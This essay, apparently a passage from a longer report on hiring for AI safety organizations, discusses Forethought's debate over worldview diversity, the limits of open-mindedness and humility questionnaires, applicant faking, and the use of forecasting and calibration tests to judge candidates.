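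Forethought has a harder problem, because its mission assumes something about the future. Its *(Senior) Research Fellow* advertisement, which closed on November 2, 2025, promised a culture where "no conclusion is a priori unacceptable" and researchers could expect to disagree frequently with their colleagues. Forethought didn't ask for a timeline or a probability of catastrophe, but it wanted people who care about "navigating rapid AI progress". Someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely could still care about preparing for it, but might not recognize themselves in that description.

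Forethought had nine staff, six of them researchers, when one of the researchers, Lizka, wrote in *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe* that the team's range of worldviews was too narrow. Lizka suspected that colleagues were partly deferring to a small group of writers on AI risk. A colleague agreed that most of the team had views similar to those writers' but didn't think deference was the main reason. Mia Taylor, who had joined about six weeks earlier, worried that the organization was a bit of an echo chamber and hoped that people who disagreed would apply.

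William MacAskill, a philosopher and senior research fellow at Forethought, wanted to correct the impression that applicants had to share his worldview. He listed subjects on which the team disagreed, including the risk of AI takeover, whether to pause AI development, and what rights AI systems should have. This list is compatible with Taylor's worry, because people can disagree about those subjects while all assuming that superintelligent AI is coming.

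### Could a "normal technology" researcher work there?

One commenter on Lizka's post mostly agreed with it but thought it would be frustrating and unproductive to hire the people who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, who expect slower change, or anyone else whose starting assumptions differed as much. The commenter suggested inviting them for a week or so instead. The commenter thought permanent staff should share some basic premises, including that superintelligent AI is possible and likely to arrive this century, and should also be fairly altruistic and give some weight to the distant future. Within those limits, the commenter welcomed disagreement about timelines, threat models and research methods.

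Lizka thought a project that assumed AI would not change the world much would be out of scope. A person who thought that assumption was probably right might still fit, provided they treated their work as a bet on the possibility that AI does transform the world. Lizka was less keen on hiring someone who came to promote the "normal technology" view and had no intention of changing their mind. But if AI turned out not to be a big deal, Lizka wanted Forethought to be able to discover this and change its mission.

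This rule is much better than a list of required premises, and the calibrated doubter could accept it. Lizka also asked everyone, including believers, to be willing to try new ways of thinking about AI and drop those that don't help. If Forethought applied that test only to doubters, it would again be screening people for their conclusions.

A third participant rejected even Lizka's limit on scope, and thought someone who expected AI to change little could usefully join Forethought to explain why and answer the counterarguments. Another participant's shortlist of people they would be very excited to see there included someone who didn't believe at all that AI would cause explosive growth or an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. The same participant thought continental philosophers and academics focused on journal publications would often be a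 poor fit, so they seem to have cared more about how people approached research than what they concluded.

Fin Moorhouse thought progress depended less on having more people to write up ideas than on finding people who have clear opinions about what matters and can defend them in good faith. Moorhouse encouraged applications from experts in fields such as law and physics who don't feel part of the AI safety community. Another researcher, if limited to one type of colleague, would have picked someone who knew a lot about AI and thought Forethought was getting it wrong. But that researcher agreed with Lizka that people who think Forethought's work is bad probably wouldn't enjoy working there.

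The participants were partly arguing about a view that some of them weren't clear about. Lizka admitted to not really remembering what the "normal technology" position was. Another commenter explained that its proponents think benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to influence the results, and that the position doesn't involve a strong belief that AI won't change the world much. The commenter thought this emphasis on deployment resembled MacAskill's recent work. An interviewer who only vaguely understands the label could therefore reject someone who would fit quite well, and would do better to ask what the candidate expects to happen.

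The practical case for shared premises is stronger in a team this small, because one new researcher who rejected them would make up a seventh of it. A visit of a few months would test whether such a colleague is useful with less commitment, and Forethought advertised visiting posts of three to twelve months. But its referral bonus may have made its staff's views less varied, because people tend to know others who think as they do. Forethought offered £10,000 to anyone who recommended a successful senior candidate it would not otherwise have found.

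Forethought has since hired more research fellows, including Linch Zhang and Zach Stein-Perlman, according to its *About us* page, but their names don't show whether the range of opinion has widened. In 2026, while recruiting for an operations job with an August deadline, Forethought described its mission as helping to prepare for "the intelligence explosion". Someone who doubts that there will be one would have no way of knowing that a person with the same doubt had been shortlisted.

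## Questionnaires on open-mindedness and intellectual humility

Psychologists have spent more than 25 years trying to measure open-mindedness with questionnaires. A questionnaire might appeal to an employer because it takes a few minutes and needn't mention AI. Every candidate also answers the same questions, unlike in Anthropic's partly unscripted culture interview. But candidates are describing themselves, and someone who wants a job can usually tell which answer sounds better.

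### How the open-mindedness scales work

The psychologist Jonathan Baron named actively open-minded thinking in the 1980s, and Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used scale for it in 1997. People rate how strongly they agree with a list of statements. An open-minded person should agree that people ought to consider evidence against their own opinions. They should disagree that changing your mind is a sign of weakness or that quick decisions are a sign of wisdom, so researchers score those answers in reverse.

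The Stanovich group has revised its scale several times. A 2007 version had 41 statements, and a later one had 30. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) recommended 13. They dropped statements about related traits such as dogmatism, along with some that favored people with particular politics.

Other researchers use even shorter lists. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) used seven statements, and Baron has used versions with eight and eleven. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, an entry in UBC Sauder's inventory of scales, describes the Haran and Baron versions as measuring whether people believe that this way of thinking is good. Someone may sincerely hold that belief and seldom act on it.

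### Humility scales and their reliability

Intellectual humility scales work in the same way. Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse (2016), in *The development and validation of the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale*, divided the trait into four parts:

- keeping one's ego separate from one's ideas
- openness to revising one's views
- respect for other people's views
- lack of overconfidence.

The 22 statements in the *Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale* include the claims that the respondent's ideas are usually better than other people's, and that others mostly have more to learn from the respondent than the other way around. A humble person should reject both.

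A shorter humility scale has six statements, including ones about accepting that one's beliefs and attitudes may be wrong and reconsidering opinions when new evidence appears. Its scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with a measure of the tendency to give flattering answers about oneself. But the respondents were online volunteers, who had much less reason than job applicants to make themselves look good.

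Researchers usually report the reliability of these scales as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a scale's statements. The table also gives the square root of each alpha, which is the highest correlation the scale could have with another measure at that reliability.

| Scale | Reliability (alpha) | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness, 13 statements | 0.84 | 0.92 |
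| Open-mindedness, 10 statements | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Open-mindedness, 7 statements | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Humility, 6 statements | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Comprehensive humility: separating ego from ideas | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Comprehensive humility: openness to revising views | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Comprehensive humility: respect for others' views | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Comprehensive humility: lack of overconfidence | 0.76 | 0.87 |

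The figure for 13 statements is estimated from data on 12 of them. The figure for ten comes from *Cognitive styles and psi*, a study of people who research or believe in the paranormal, and the figure for seven comes from *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?*. The statements that people should consider opposing evidence and that they should revise their beliefs come closest to defining open-mindedness, but they fitted badly with the other five in the science fiction study, perhaps because nearly everyone agrees with them.

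A high alpha doesn't show that people answer truthfully. Candidates who exaggerate on every statement are answering consistently, so as a group they could also produce a high alpha.

In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, the four parts of the comprehensive scale correlated with one another only between 0.17 and 0.39. A person can therefore respect other people's views and still be overconfident, which an employer who looked only at the total score would miss.

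### What the scores predict, and the bias they miss

Open-mindedness scores predict how well people reason on many laboratory problems. In a famous one, people read about a woman named Linda who cares about discrimination and social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many choose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Stanovich and Toplak report that the 30-statement scale correlated with all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking. For 17 of them, it helped predict performance even after accounting for cognitive ability.

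People with higher scores are also less superstitious and believe fewer conspiracy theories. The correlation with superstition ranged from −0.38 to −0.59 in several of the group's studies using later versions of the scale. The correlation with belief in conspiracy theories ranged from −0.07 to −0.48 across various versions. Haran and colleagues found that high scorers gathered more information before making an estimate, which helped make their estimates more accurate.

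Intelligence probably explains some of this. Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found a correlation of 0.43 between self-reported open-mindedness and measured intelligence in 670 people. An employer that already gives an abstract reasoning assessment, as GovAI does, would therefore learn less from the questionnaire than its correlations suggest.

Scores on open-mindedness questionnaires do not predict myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence more favorably when it supports one's own view. In one kind of experiment, people list arguments for and against their position on a public issue, and most list more arguments for their own side. People who score high on open-mindedness show this bias about as much as people who score low. Other researchers found the same when they asked people to judge the strength of political arguments. Stanovich and Toplak call the result disconcerting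 because avoiding myside bias is central to the leading accounts of actively open-minded thinking.

Their explanation is that people can detach themselves from ordinary beliefs much more easily than from convictions. They give the example of an argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because things that aren't alive could need water too. Open-minded people are better at noticing this. But most people don't care much whether roses are living things, and they react differently when an argument threatens a belief tied to their morals or identity.

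For many people who work on AI safety, the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe is probably a conviction of this kind. They may have changed careers and moved cities because of it. Someone who has spent years calling the danger exaggerated may be just as committed to that view. An open-mindedness questionnaire is therefore likely to be least informative about how candidates think about AI risk, which is where the employer most needs them to be open-minded.

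Myside bias also varies a lot from topic to topic in the same person. A candidate who weighs evidence about nuclear power fairly may not do so with evidence about AI, so an employer would have to test for the bias on questions about AI. Stanovich and Toplak add that the bias isn't always irrational. The calibrated believer among the four invented applicants, for example, may have good reason to doubt a single study that contradicts many others.

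A very high score isn't necessarily ideal either. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* notes that most people would be more rational if they were more reflective and flexible, but that this doesn't mean they should always maximize these habits. Someone who constantly reopens every question would be hard to work with.

### How the word "belief" made religious people look closed-minded

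In 1999 the Stanovich group expanded its scale with nine statements about whether people should revise a belief when evidence conflicts with it. The statements didn't specify any belief. Years later, other researchers began to report large negative correlations between open-mindedness and religiosity. Piazza and Landy found correlations from −0.58 to −0.70, depending on how they measured religious belief. Two other groups found −0.61 and −0.67.

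Stanovich and Toplak were puzzled, because more than a dozen of their own studies had consistently found correlations between −0.25 and −0.40. They noticed that the other researchers used short scales in which at least half of the statements were about revising beliefs. Piazza and Landy's scale had five such statements out of seven. In the Stanovich group's longer versions, 24% to 30% of the statements were about revising beliefs.

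Stanovich and Toplak described the problem in 2019, in *The need for intellectual diversity in psychological science*. A secular person who agrees that people should revise their beliefs may be thinking of a preference for Pepsi over Coke, while a religious person may be thinking of faith in God, which is far harder to give up. The secular person is in effect answering an easier question. To make secular readers feel the difference, Stanovich and Toplak later asked them to imagine that the belief in question was that they had been right to vote against Donald Trump.

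Stanovich and Toplak reanalyzed their existing data and found that the belief-revision statements correlated more strongly with religiosity than the other statements did. The other statements predicted superstition and belief in conspiracy theories just as well, so the scale could predict both without the belief-revision statements. They then ran a new experiment, which confirmed that the word "belief" affected religious people's answers more than other people's. In a separate study, replacing "belief" with "opinion" weakened the correlation with religiosity from −0.42 to −0.20.

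| Source of the estimate | Correlation between open-mindedness and religiosity |
|---|---|
| Other groups' short scales, at least half belief-revision statements | −0.58 to −0.70 |
| The Stanovich group's longer scales | −0.25 to −0.40 |
| Separate study, with the word "belief" | −0.42 |
| The same study, with the word "opinion" | −0.20 |
| Stanovich and Toplak's conclusion about the true size | −0.20 to −0.30 |

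A correlation of −0.65 would mean that religiosity accounts for 42% of the variation in open-mindedness scores. At −0.25, it accounts for about 6%. Researchers sometimes correct a correlation for unreliable measurement by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the short scale had a reliability of 0.61 and the measure of religiosity 0.90, an observed correlation of −0.70 would become −0.94. Psychologists might then have told the public that being religious was practically the same as being closed-minded.

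Everyone who wrote the statements was secular. Stanovich and Toplak admitted that they would have noticed the problem sooner if people like themselves had scored as closed-minded. This describes myside bias in the people who built the open-mindedness test. Stanovich told The College Fix (*Study finds need for intellectual diversity in psychological sciences*) that he had wanted to publish quickly so that other researchers would learn of the possible error.

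Humility scales may have the same fault. In the same 2023 notes, Stanovich and Toplak count five belief-revision statements in the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale, including one about being open to revising "important beliefs". A religious person and a secular person could easily have different beliefs in mind when they respond to that statement too.

### How a test could smuggle in a conclusion about AI

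If an AI safety organization writes its own questionnaire and includes the statement "I have changed my mind about AI risk" to test willingness to update, the item could favor applicants who already worry about AI. Many of them began, like most of the public, by not thinking about it, so they have a change of mind to report, while someone who looked carefully at the arguments and remained doubtful does not.

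In an invented pool of 100 equally open-minded applicants, 50 believe that AI poses a substantial risk and 50 doubt it. Thirty of the believers used to be doubters, and ten of the doubters used to be believers. If everyone answers honestly, 60% of the believers and 20% of the doubters agree with the statement, so agreement has a correlation of about 0.41 with belief in a substantial risk. An employer that selected applicants who agreed would favor believers while thinking it had stopped screening for beliefs.

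General statements could have the opposite effect. When asked whether some opinions are too important to abandon, someone who has devoted a career to AI risk may think of AI risk, while an engineer from outside the field may think of a favorite programming language. Like the religious person in Stanovich and Toplak's example, the person who works on AI risk could then look more dogmatic than the engineer without being so.

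Statements about authority need similar care. Stanovich and Toplak removed a statement about looking to religious authorities for moral guidance because the scale had no matching statement about secular authorities. A questionnaire that gave credit for distrusting AI executives' reassurances but not for distrusting safety researchers' warnings would similarly favor people who believe in AI risk.

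An employer could catch some of these problems by asking several doubters to read the questionnaire before using it. It could also compare how believers and doubters with the same total score answer each statement. A large gap on one statement would be a reason to rewrite it, though this comparison wouldn't work if most of the statements were biased in the same direction. An employer whose staff are nearly all believers would also have trouble making it.

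### Whether other people see the same humility

If people describe themselves accurately, those who know them well should mostly agree. Meagher, Leman, Bias and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Contrasting self-report and consensus ratings of intellectual humility and arrogance* by having 103 students who had worked in the same small groups for a semester rate themselves and one another. After a correction for unreliable measurement, self-ratings and group ratings of humility correlated at 0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample that size. For intellectual arrogance, the correlation was 0.39.

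Students who called themselves intellectually humble also tended to rate their own competence, leadership and humor more highly than their groups did. Meagher and colleagues thought it more likely that students who wanted to look good claimed humility along with other good qualities than that their groups had underrated them. They used a short, unvalidated set of questions, so a better scale might do somewhat better.

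The group ratings were also flawed, because students' ratings of humility correlated almost perfectly with their ratings of agreeableness (0.98 after correction). An employer who asked former colleagues about a candidate's humility might mostly learn whether the candidate was pleasant. That could count against a doubter who politely but repeatedly asked for better evidence.

In an earlier experiment, Meagher and colleagues had strangers work on tasks together for at most half an hour and then rate one another. The strangers agreed fairly well about who was extraverted but essentially not at all about who was intellectually humble. About a third of the variation in humility ratings came from some raters giving everyone higher marks than other raters did.

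Longer acquaintance seems to help, but not much. The people who rated the participants in *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* had known them for about 14 years on average, and most were friends, relatives or partners. Their ratings of open-mindedness correlated with the participants' own at 0.34. This correlation can't show whose ratings were right, and it may not apply well to job references because only about one in ten raters was a colleague.

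The most discouraging result comes from comparing people's self-descriptions with their behavior. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, researchers coded how humbly people behaved in a real group discussion. The four parts of the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale correlated with that behavior between −0.07 and 0.05, which is practically zero. One discussion is a small sample of anyone's conduct, and the relationship might be stronger across many. But an employer who used the scale to predict how someone would behave in a single important meeting would have done about as well by guessing at random.

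### What happens when a job depends on the answers

Job applicants describe themselves more favorably on personality questionnaires than non-applicants do. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies that compared the two groups. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness, which puts the average applicant at about the 67th percentile of non-applicants. They scored 0.44 higher on emotional stability but only 0.13 higher on openness.

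Openness is the trait in these studies closest to open-mindedness, but its figure of 0.13 offers only limited reassurance. Openness in general personality tests also covers things like imagination and a love of art, and most of it has little to do with actively open-minded thinking. Birkeland and colleagues also found that the pattern differed for certain jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate the qualities a job seems to need. Coefficient Giving lists openness among its published values, so its applicants would have more reason than most to exaggerate it.

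*Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* combines 20 studies that tested the same people both as applicants and when little was at stake. They described themselves more favorably as applicants, and since the same people took both tests, this difference doesn't arise because people who apply for jobs are more conscientious than people who don't.

People can exaggerate on questionnaires more than job applicants usually do. According to Rosse, a management researcher, a 1995 meta-analysis by Ones, Viswesvaran and Korbin found that faking could raise scores by nearly half a standard deviation. In 1999 Viswesvaran and Ones compared people told to make a good impression with people told to answer honestly. Birkeland and colleagues later found smaller differences among real applicants, probably because most applicants exaggerate only slightly or because only some of them fake.

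When only some applicants fake, faking can barely raise the average score and still greatly affect who gets hired. Suppose one applicant in five exaggerates by a full standard deviation and everyone else is honest. The average score rises by just 0.2 standard deviations. But if the scores follow a normal distribution and the employer hires the top tenth, about 55% of the people hired will be exaggerators. If it hires the top half, about 32% will be. Questionnaires are therefore especially risky for picking the best few candidates from a large pool, as popular AI safety employers have to do.

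### Tests that are harder to fake

One way to reduce faking is to make candidates choose between statements that sound equally good. For example, they might have to say whether "I look for evidence against my own views" or "I finish what I start" describes them better. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* combined studies of such forced-choice tests and found that scores rose by only 0.06 standard deviations when something was at stake. The tests worked best when the statements in each set were similarly flattering.

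That result comes from general personality tests. An applicant who has read that an employer values openness to evidence could guess which of the two statements to choose, so the employer would have to pair statements that its own applicants think it values equally. It could find such pairs by asking volunteers to imagine applying and say which answer they would give.

Situational judgment tests describe a problem at work and ask candidates to rate or rank possible responses. George (2020) found that these tests were harder to fake than ordinary personality statements, and that ranking was harder to fake than rating when the test measured conscientiousness. However, the tests didn't predict supervisors' ratings of job performance any better. People can know the best response to a problem without being likely to give it, so making a test harder to fake doesn't by itself make it more valid.

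Behavioral tests don't rely on self-description. *The Ideological Turing Test*, published in 2025, proposes such a test as a measure of open-mindedness and perspective-taking. In this kind of test, people argue for a view they reject, and judges who hold that view rate how convincing the argument is. An AI safety employer could ask candidates who believe AI is dangerous to explain why the danger might be small, and candidates who doubt it to explain why the danger might be large. Candidates should write their answers under supervision, since an AI model could easily produce a good one.

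This would be a much better test than asking candidates whether they respect opposing views, because they can't pass it without understanding one. But it doesn't show whether they would ever change their minds. A dogmatic believer who had studied the doubters' arguments for years to refute them would do very well.

Stanovich and Toplak suggest a more direct approach of finding out what someone believes about a contested issue, presenting evidence against that belief, and seeing how they respond. For AI risk, an employer could use the pair of flawed studies suggested earlier for METR's work tests, one alarming and one reassuring, but give both to every candidate. A fair-minded candidate should criticize both about equally. The employer would need to use several pairs to score one person reliably, and to check with both believers in AI risk and doubters that the flaws were equally easy to spot.

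### Using the scales in research and in hiring

The questionnaires are most useful when people have nothing to gain from the result. A researcher could give the 13-statement scale anonymously to staff at many AI safety organizations and ask separately for their estimates of AI risk. This would show whether believers and doubters differ in how much they endorse open-minded thinking, though not in how fairly they treat evidence about AI. A single small organization couldn't learn much this way. If the true correlation between scores and risk estimates were 0.2, a survey of 50 people would detect it at the usual significance level only about 28% of the time.

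An employer could also use an anonymous survey to see whether its applicants differ from the people it hires. It would have to keep the answers away from anyone making hiring decisions, and tell applicants this. Some would exaggerate anyway in case the promise was false, but probably fewer than if the job depended on their answers.

Employers have no good reason to use the existing scales to decide whom to hire for AI safety work. Choosing applicants with high scores would probably select for general reasoning ability, which a work test can measure more directly, and for willingness to exaggerate. Even if every applicant answered honestly, an employer would have no reason to expect high scorers to be fairer than the rest when a result contradicted their beliefs about AI.

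## Tests of forecasting and calibration

In a forecasting test, candidates estimate how likely various events are, and employers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. Candidates can't raise their scores by describing themselves as humble, so the test avoids the worst problem with questionnaires. It can also measure calibration in the technical sense, which none of Anthropic's reported interview questions does. But luck heavily affects the scores, and most of the research concerns events that were weeks or months away, while beliefs about AI risk often concern decades.

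### The Brier score

Researchers usually score a forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a candidate gives a 90% chance that a company will release a new AI model by June, and a 40% chance that a state will pass an AI bill by then. If the company releases the model but the bill fails, the forecasts score 0.01 and 0.16.

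- The model forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- The bill forecast scores (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16.

The candidate's average is 0.085. Someone who said 50% both times would score 0.25, and someone who was certain and wrong both times would score 1.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards people for saying what they think. If an event has a 70% chance, a candidate who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 100% can expect 0.30. However, this stops working if the employer hires only the top scorer. Suppose ten applicants correctly believe that each of five independent events has a 70% chance. Nine say 70% for each event, and the tenth says 100%. There is a 17% chance that all five events happen, in which case the tenth applicant gets a perfect score and is hired. Each honest applicant has only a 9% chance of being hired. An employer can reduce the incentive to exaggerate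 by setting a pass mark that well-calibrated people usually reach, and choosing among those who pass on other grounds.

A Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which the table calls discrimination. Three invented forecasters each judge ten events, of which five happen. One gives every event a 50% chance. The other two sort the events into the same two groups of five. Four events happen in the likely group and one happens in the unlikely group. The careful sorter gives each event in the likely group an 80% chance and each event in the unlikely group a 20% chance, while the overconfident sorter gives them 95% and 5%.

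| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Careful sorter (80% and 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident sorter (95% and 5%) | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives a group of events and how often those events happen. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency of 50%. The Brier score here is 0.25 plus the calibration error minus the discrimination.

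The overconfident sorter scores better than the perfectly calibrated person who says 50% to everything, because knowing which events are likely improves the score more in this example than avoiding overconfidence does. An employer who wants calibration should therefore measure it separately. A candidate with an excellent Brier score may still be overconfident, and one with a mediocre score may be well calibrated but know little about the subject.

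### How many questions a test needs

On a test of 20 independent questions, a perfectly calibrated candidate who is 70% sure of each answer can easily get from 50% to 90% right. With 100 questions, the range narrows to 61% to 79%.

An overconfident candidate might also say 70% every time but be right only 55% of the time. An employer might then set a pass mark about halfway between the two.

| Number of questions | Pass mark | Calibrated candidates who fail | Overconfident candidates who pass |
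|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 right | 11% | 41% |
| 100 | 63 right | about 5% | about 7% |

The short test would let through two in five overconfident candidates. The long test works well, but it has 100 questions, and few applicants would answer that many for a job they probably won't get.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI often aren't. If progress is faster than expected one year, a person who always predicts rapid progress will do well on most questions about new models, benchmarks and investment. When the outcomes of 20 questions have an average correlation of 0.2, a candidate's share of correct answers varies as much as it would on about four independent questions. An employer should therefore include questions on subjects that have little to do with AI, such as elections, commodity prices and sport.

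### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, launched a forecasting tournament between university research groups. The Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania won in each of the first two years. It recruited thousands of volunteers over its lifetime and called the best of them superforecasters. Its results are the best evidence that forecasting is a lasting skill.

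Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analyzed 743 volunteers who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. The tournament had 199 questions about world politics and economics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012. People chose which questions to answer, 121 on average, and could revise a forecast until its question closed. Their average score was 0.30, clearly better than the 0.53 that someone would get by giving every possible answer the same probability. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared gaps for all the possible answers, so on a yes-or-no question their scores are twice as large as those in the examples above.

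Differences in forecasting accuracy tended to persist. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted about 15 questions each. Over the rest of the two years, the two groups' accuracy differed by more than half a standard deviation on average. Fifteen questions were therefore enough to distinguish the best forecasters from the worst as groups, though many individuals must have been placed in the wrong group.

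The forecasters' scores had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.88. If that figure is for the 121 questions a typical volunteer answered, the standard formula for shortening a test gives a reliability of about 0.55 for 20 questions. That is slightly lower than the reliability of the weakest open-mindedness scale in the previous section, which takes perhaps a minute to fill in.

The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with accuracy. A positive number means that people who had more of something forecast more accurately.

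| What Mellers and colleagues measured | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question (revising more often) | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence, several tests combined | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking, seven statements | 0.10 |

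Open-mindedness is the weakest predictor in the table. If an employer hired the top tenth of applicants by their answers to those seven statements, the average person hired would be at about the 57th percentile for accuracy. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because the scale was not very reliable and most volunteers rated themselves highly on it. But when Mellers and colleagues controlled for intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, the scale's additional predictive value was no longer distinguishable from chance, though it had a small effect in a fuller model.

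How often people revised their forecasts predicted accuracy much better. Those who revised often did better because they came back when there was news. Their first forecasts were no more accurate than other people's after controlling for the other measures. The number of revisions therefore reflects diligence as well as openness, and a candidate who merely changes their mind a lot in conversation may have neither.

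An employer can't see those habits in an application form. Mellers and colleagues imagined a forecaster applying for a job to compare what an employer could learn at each stage. Tests taken beforehand, covering intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, had a combined correlation of 0.31 with accuracy. The correlation was 0.34 for working conditions (training and teamwork), 0.54 for behavior on the job (revisions and time spent), and 0.64 for all three together. METR can observe some of this behavior in its in-person trial of about two days, though a candidate can be diligent for two days without being habitually so.

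The volunteers resemble the people who apply for AI safety jobs more than the general public does. All had a degree, nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training, and they did about as well as MIT students on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, so the correlations should be a reasonable guide to a well-educated pool of applicants. However, the volunteers had stuck for two years with a hobby that paid them only a few hundred dollars, and nobody's career depended on the scores.

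### Track records and training

Some applicants already have a public forecasting record. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used two seasons of a later geopolitical tournament to compare such records with psychological tests taken beforehand. Intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. The tests were useful when forecasters had little past performance, but their records became the better predictor once they had answered more questions.

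A good forecasting record takes a long time to build. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), the Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. An employer could give credit for such a record, but requiring one would exclude nearly everyone, including people with children or second jobs who have no free evenings.

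Training also improves forecasting, so an employer can teach some of the skill instead of hiring for all of it. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to training and to teams, and both improved accuracy. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for wishful thinking. The correlation between training and accuracy was 0.17, which is an improvement of about 0.35 standard deviations if about half the volunteers were trained. That is twice what an employer would gain by hiring only the top tenth of applicants on the open-mindedness scale, and training doesn't require rejecting applicants.

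Training also affects a test's fairness, because a candidate who has practiced forecasting will score higher than an equally talented one who hasn't. Unlike rehearsing a humble answer for an interview, practicing forecasting improves the skill being tested. But an employer who wants to know how people will do after a month in the job should give every candidate the same short lesson before the test.

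### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, set out to build a test that would identify accurate forecasters quickly and cheaply. A team led by Mark Himmelstein produced *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which takes an hour and combines real forecasting questions with puzzles.

*Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes a study with seven weekly waves in which 1,194 people answered questions drawn from a set of 32, on subjects including finance, politics, technology and energy. They gave five increasing numbers for an uncertain quantity, such as a fuel price, rather than one probability. The numbers show what a person expects and how wide a range they think possible, so one question reveals more than a yes-or-no forecast does.

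The puzzles need no waiting. One checks for denominator neglect, such as thinking that 9 in 100 is a bigger share than 1 in 10. Another tests whether people revise a probability by the right amount. An invented example shows the principle. A candidate thinks a bill has a 30% chance of becoming law, and then learns that a committee has approved it. Committees approve 80% of the bills that eventually pass and 40% of those that eventually fail. By Bayes' rule the new probability is

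(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%.

A candidate who stays at 30% has ignored the news, and one who jumps to 80% has overreacted.

According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the full test explains 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who took part in the Good Judgment Project, described an earlier version in a post also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. That version explained more than 60% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.77), and the puzzles alone explained about 40% (about 0.63). Even the puzzles alone predicted accuracy much better than Mellers and colleagues' tests, which had a correlation of 0.31, probably because the puzzles are much closer to what forecasters do.

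These figures are impressive, but they measure how well one set of forecasts predicts another that the same volunteers made a few weeks earlier or later. They don't show how accurate someone will be in five years, or how well they will choose grants. The puzzles also measure ability more than disposition. A person may calculate the right answer to a puzzle about a committee and still explain away an awkward result about AI, as open-minded people do when evidence threatens their convictions.

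People who scored in the top 20% on the test were about as accurate at forecasting as known superforecasters, but only two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. An employer who interviewed only the top quarter would therefore turn away a third of them. De Neufville noted that the earlier version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, so an employer could more safely use it to reject the bottom of the pool than to rank the top.

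The forecasting questions take at least a month to resolve, but an employer could wait that long. Coefficient Giving planned to make offers about three months after applications for its technical safety jobs closed, so it could have asked for forecasts on the application form and scored them before its final interviews.

De Neufville also describes a way to score people without waiting for the outcome, by measuring how close they come to the average forecast of a large group. This works almost as well as waiting because the group is usually fairly accurate. Using it for questions about AI would be a serious mistake, because an employer that scored candidates by their distance from the staff's average estimate would be screening for their conclusions rather than their calibration.

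### Whether overconfidence carries over between subjects

An employer can also measure calibration with a general-knowledge quiz. Candidates answer each question and say how confident they are in their answer. Because the correct answers are already known, the employer can score the quiz the same day. The quiz is useful only if people who are overconfident about general knowledge are also overconfident about AI.

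Psychologists distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, and overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your answer is right, and it harms calibration most directly. In their encyclopedia entry *Overconfidence*, Moore and Dev (2017) doubted that overconfidence is a general personality trait.

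Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, found more support for one. In their task, people try to identify a series of images, say after each how confident they are, and estimate how many they got right. Across several studies totaling 1,293 participants, the task predicted a broader range of behavior than measures of overestimation based on reasoning or numerical problems. People who overestimated their performance on it were more likely to believe conspiracy theories and to claim knowledge they didn't have, and were worse at telling true news headlines from false ones. Scores on the task were also more stable when people were retested than scores on the other two measures.

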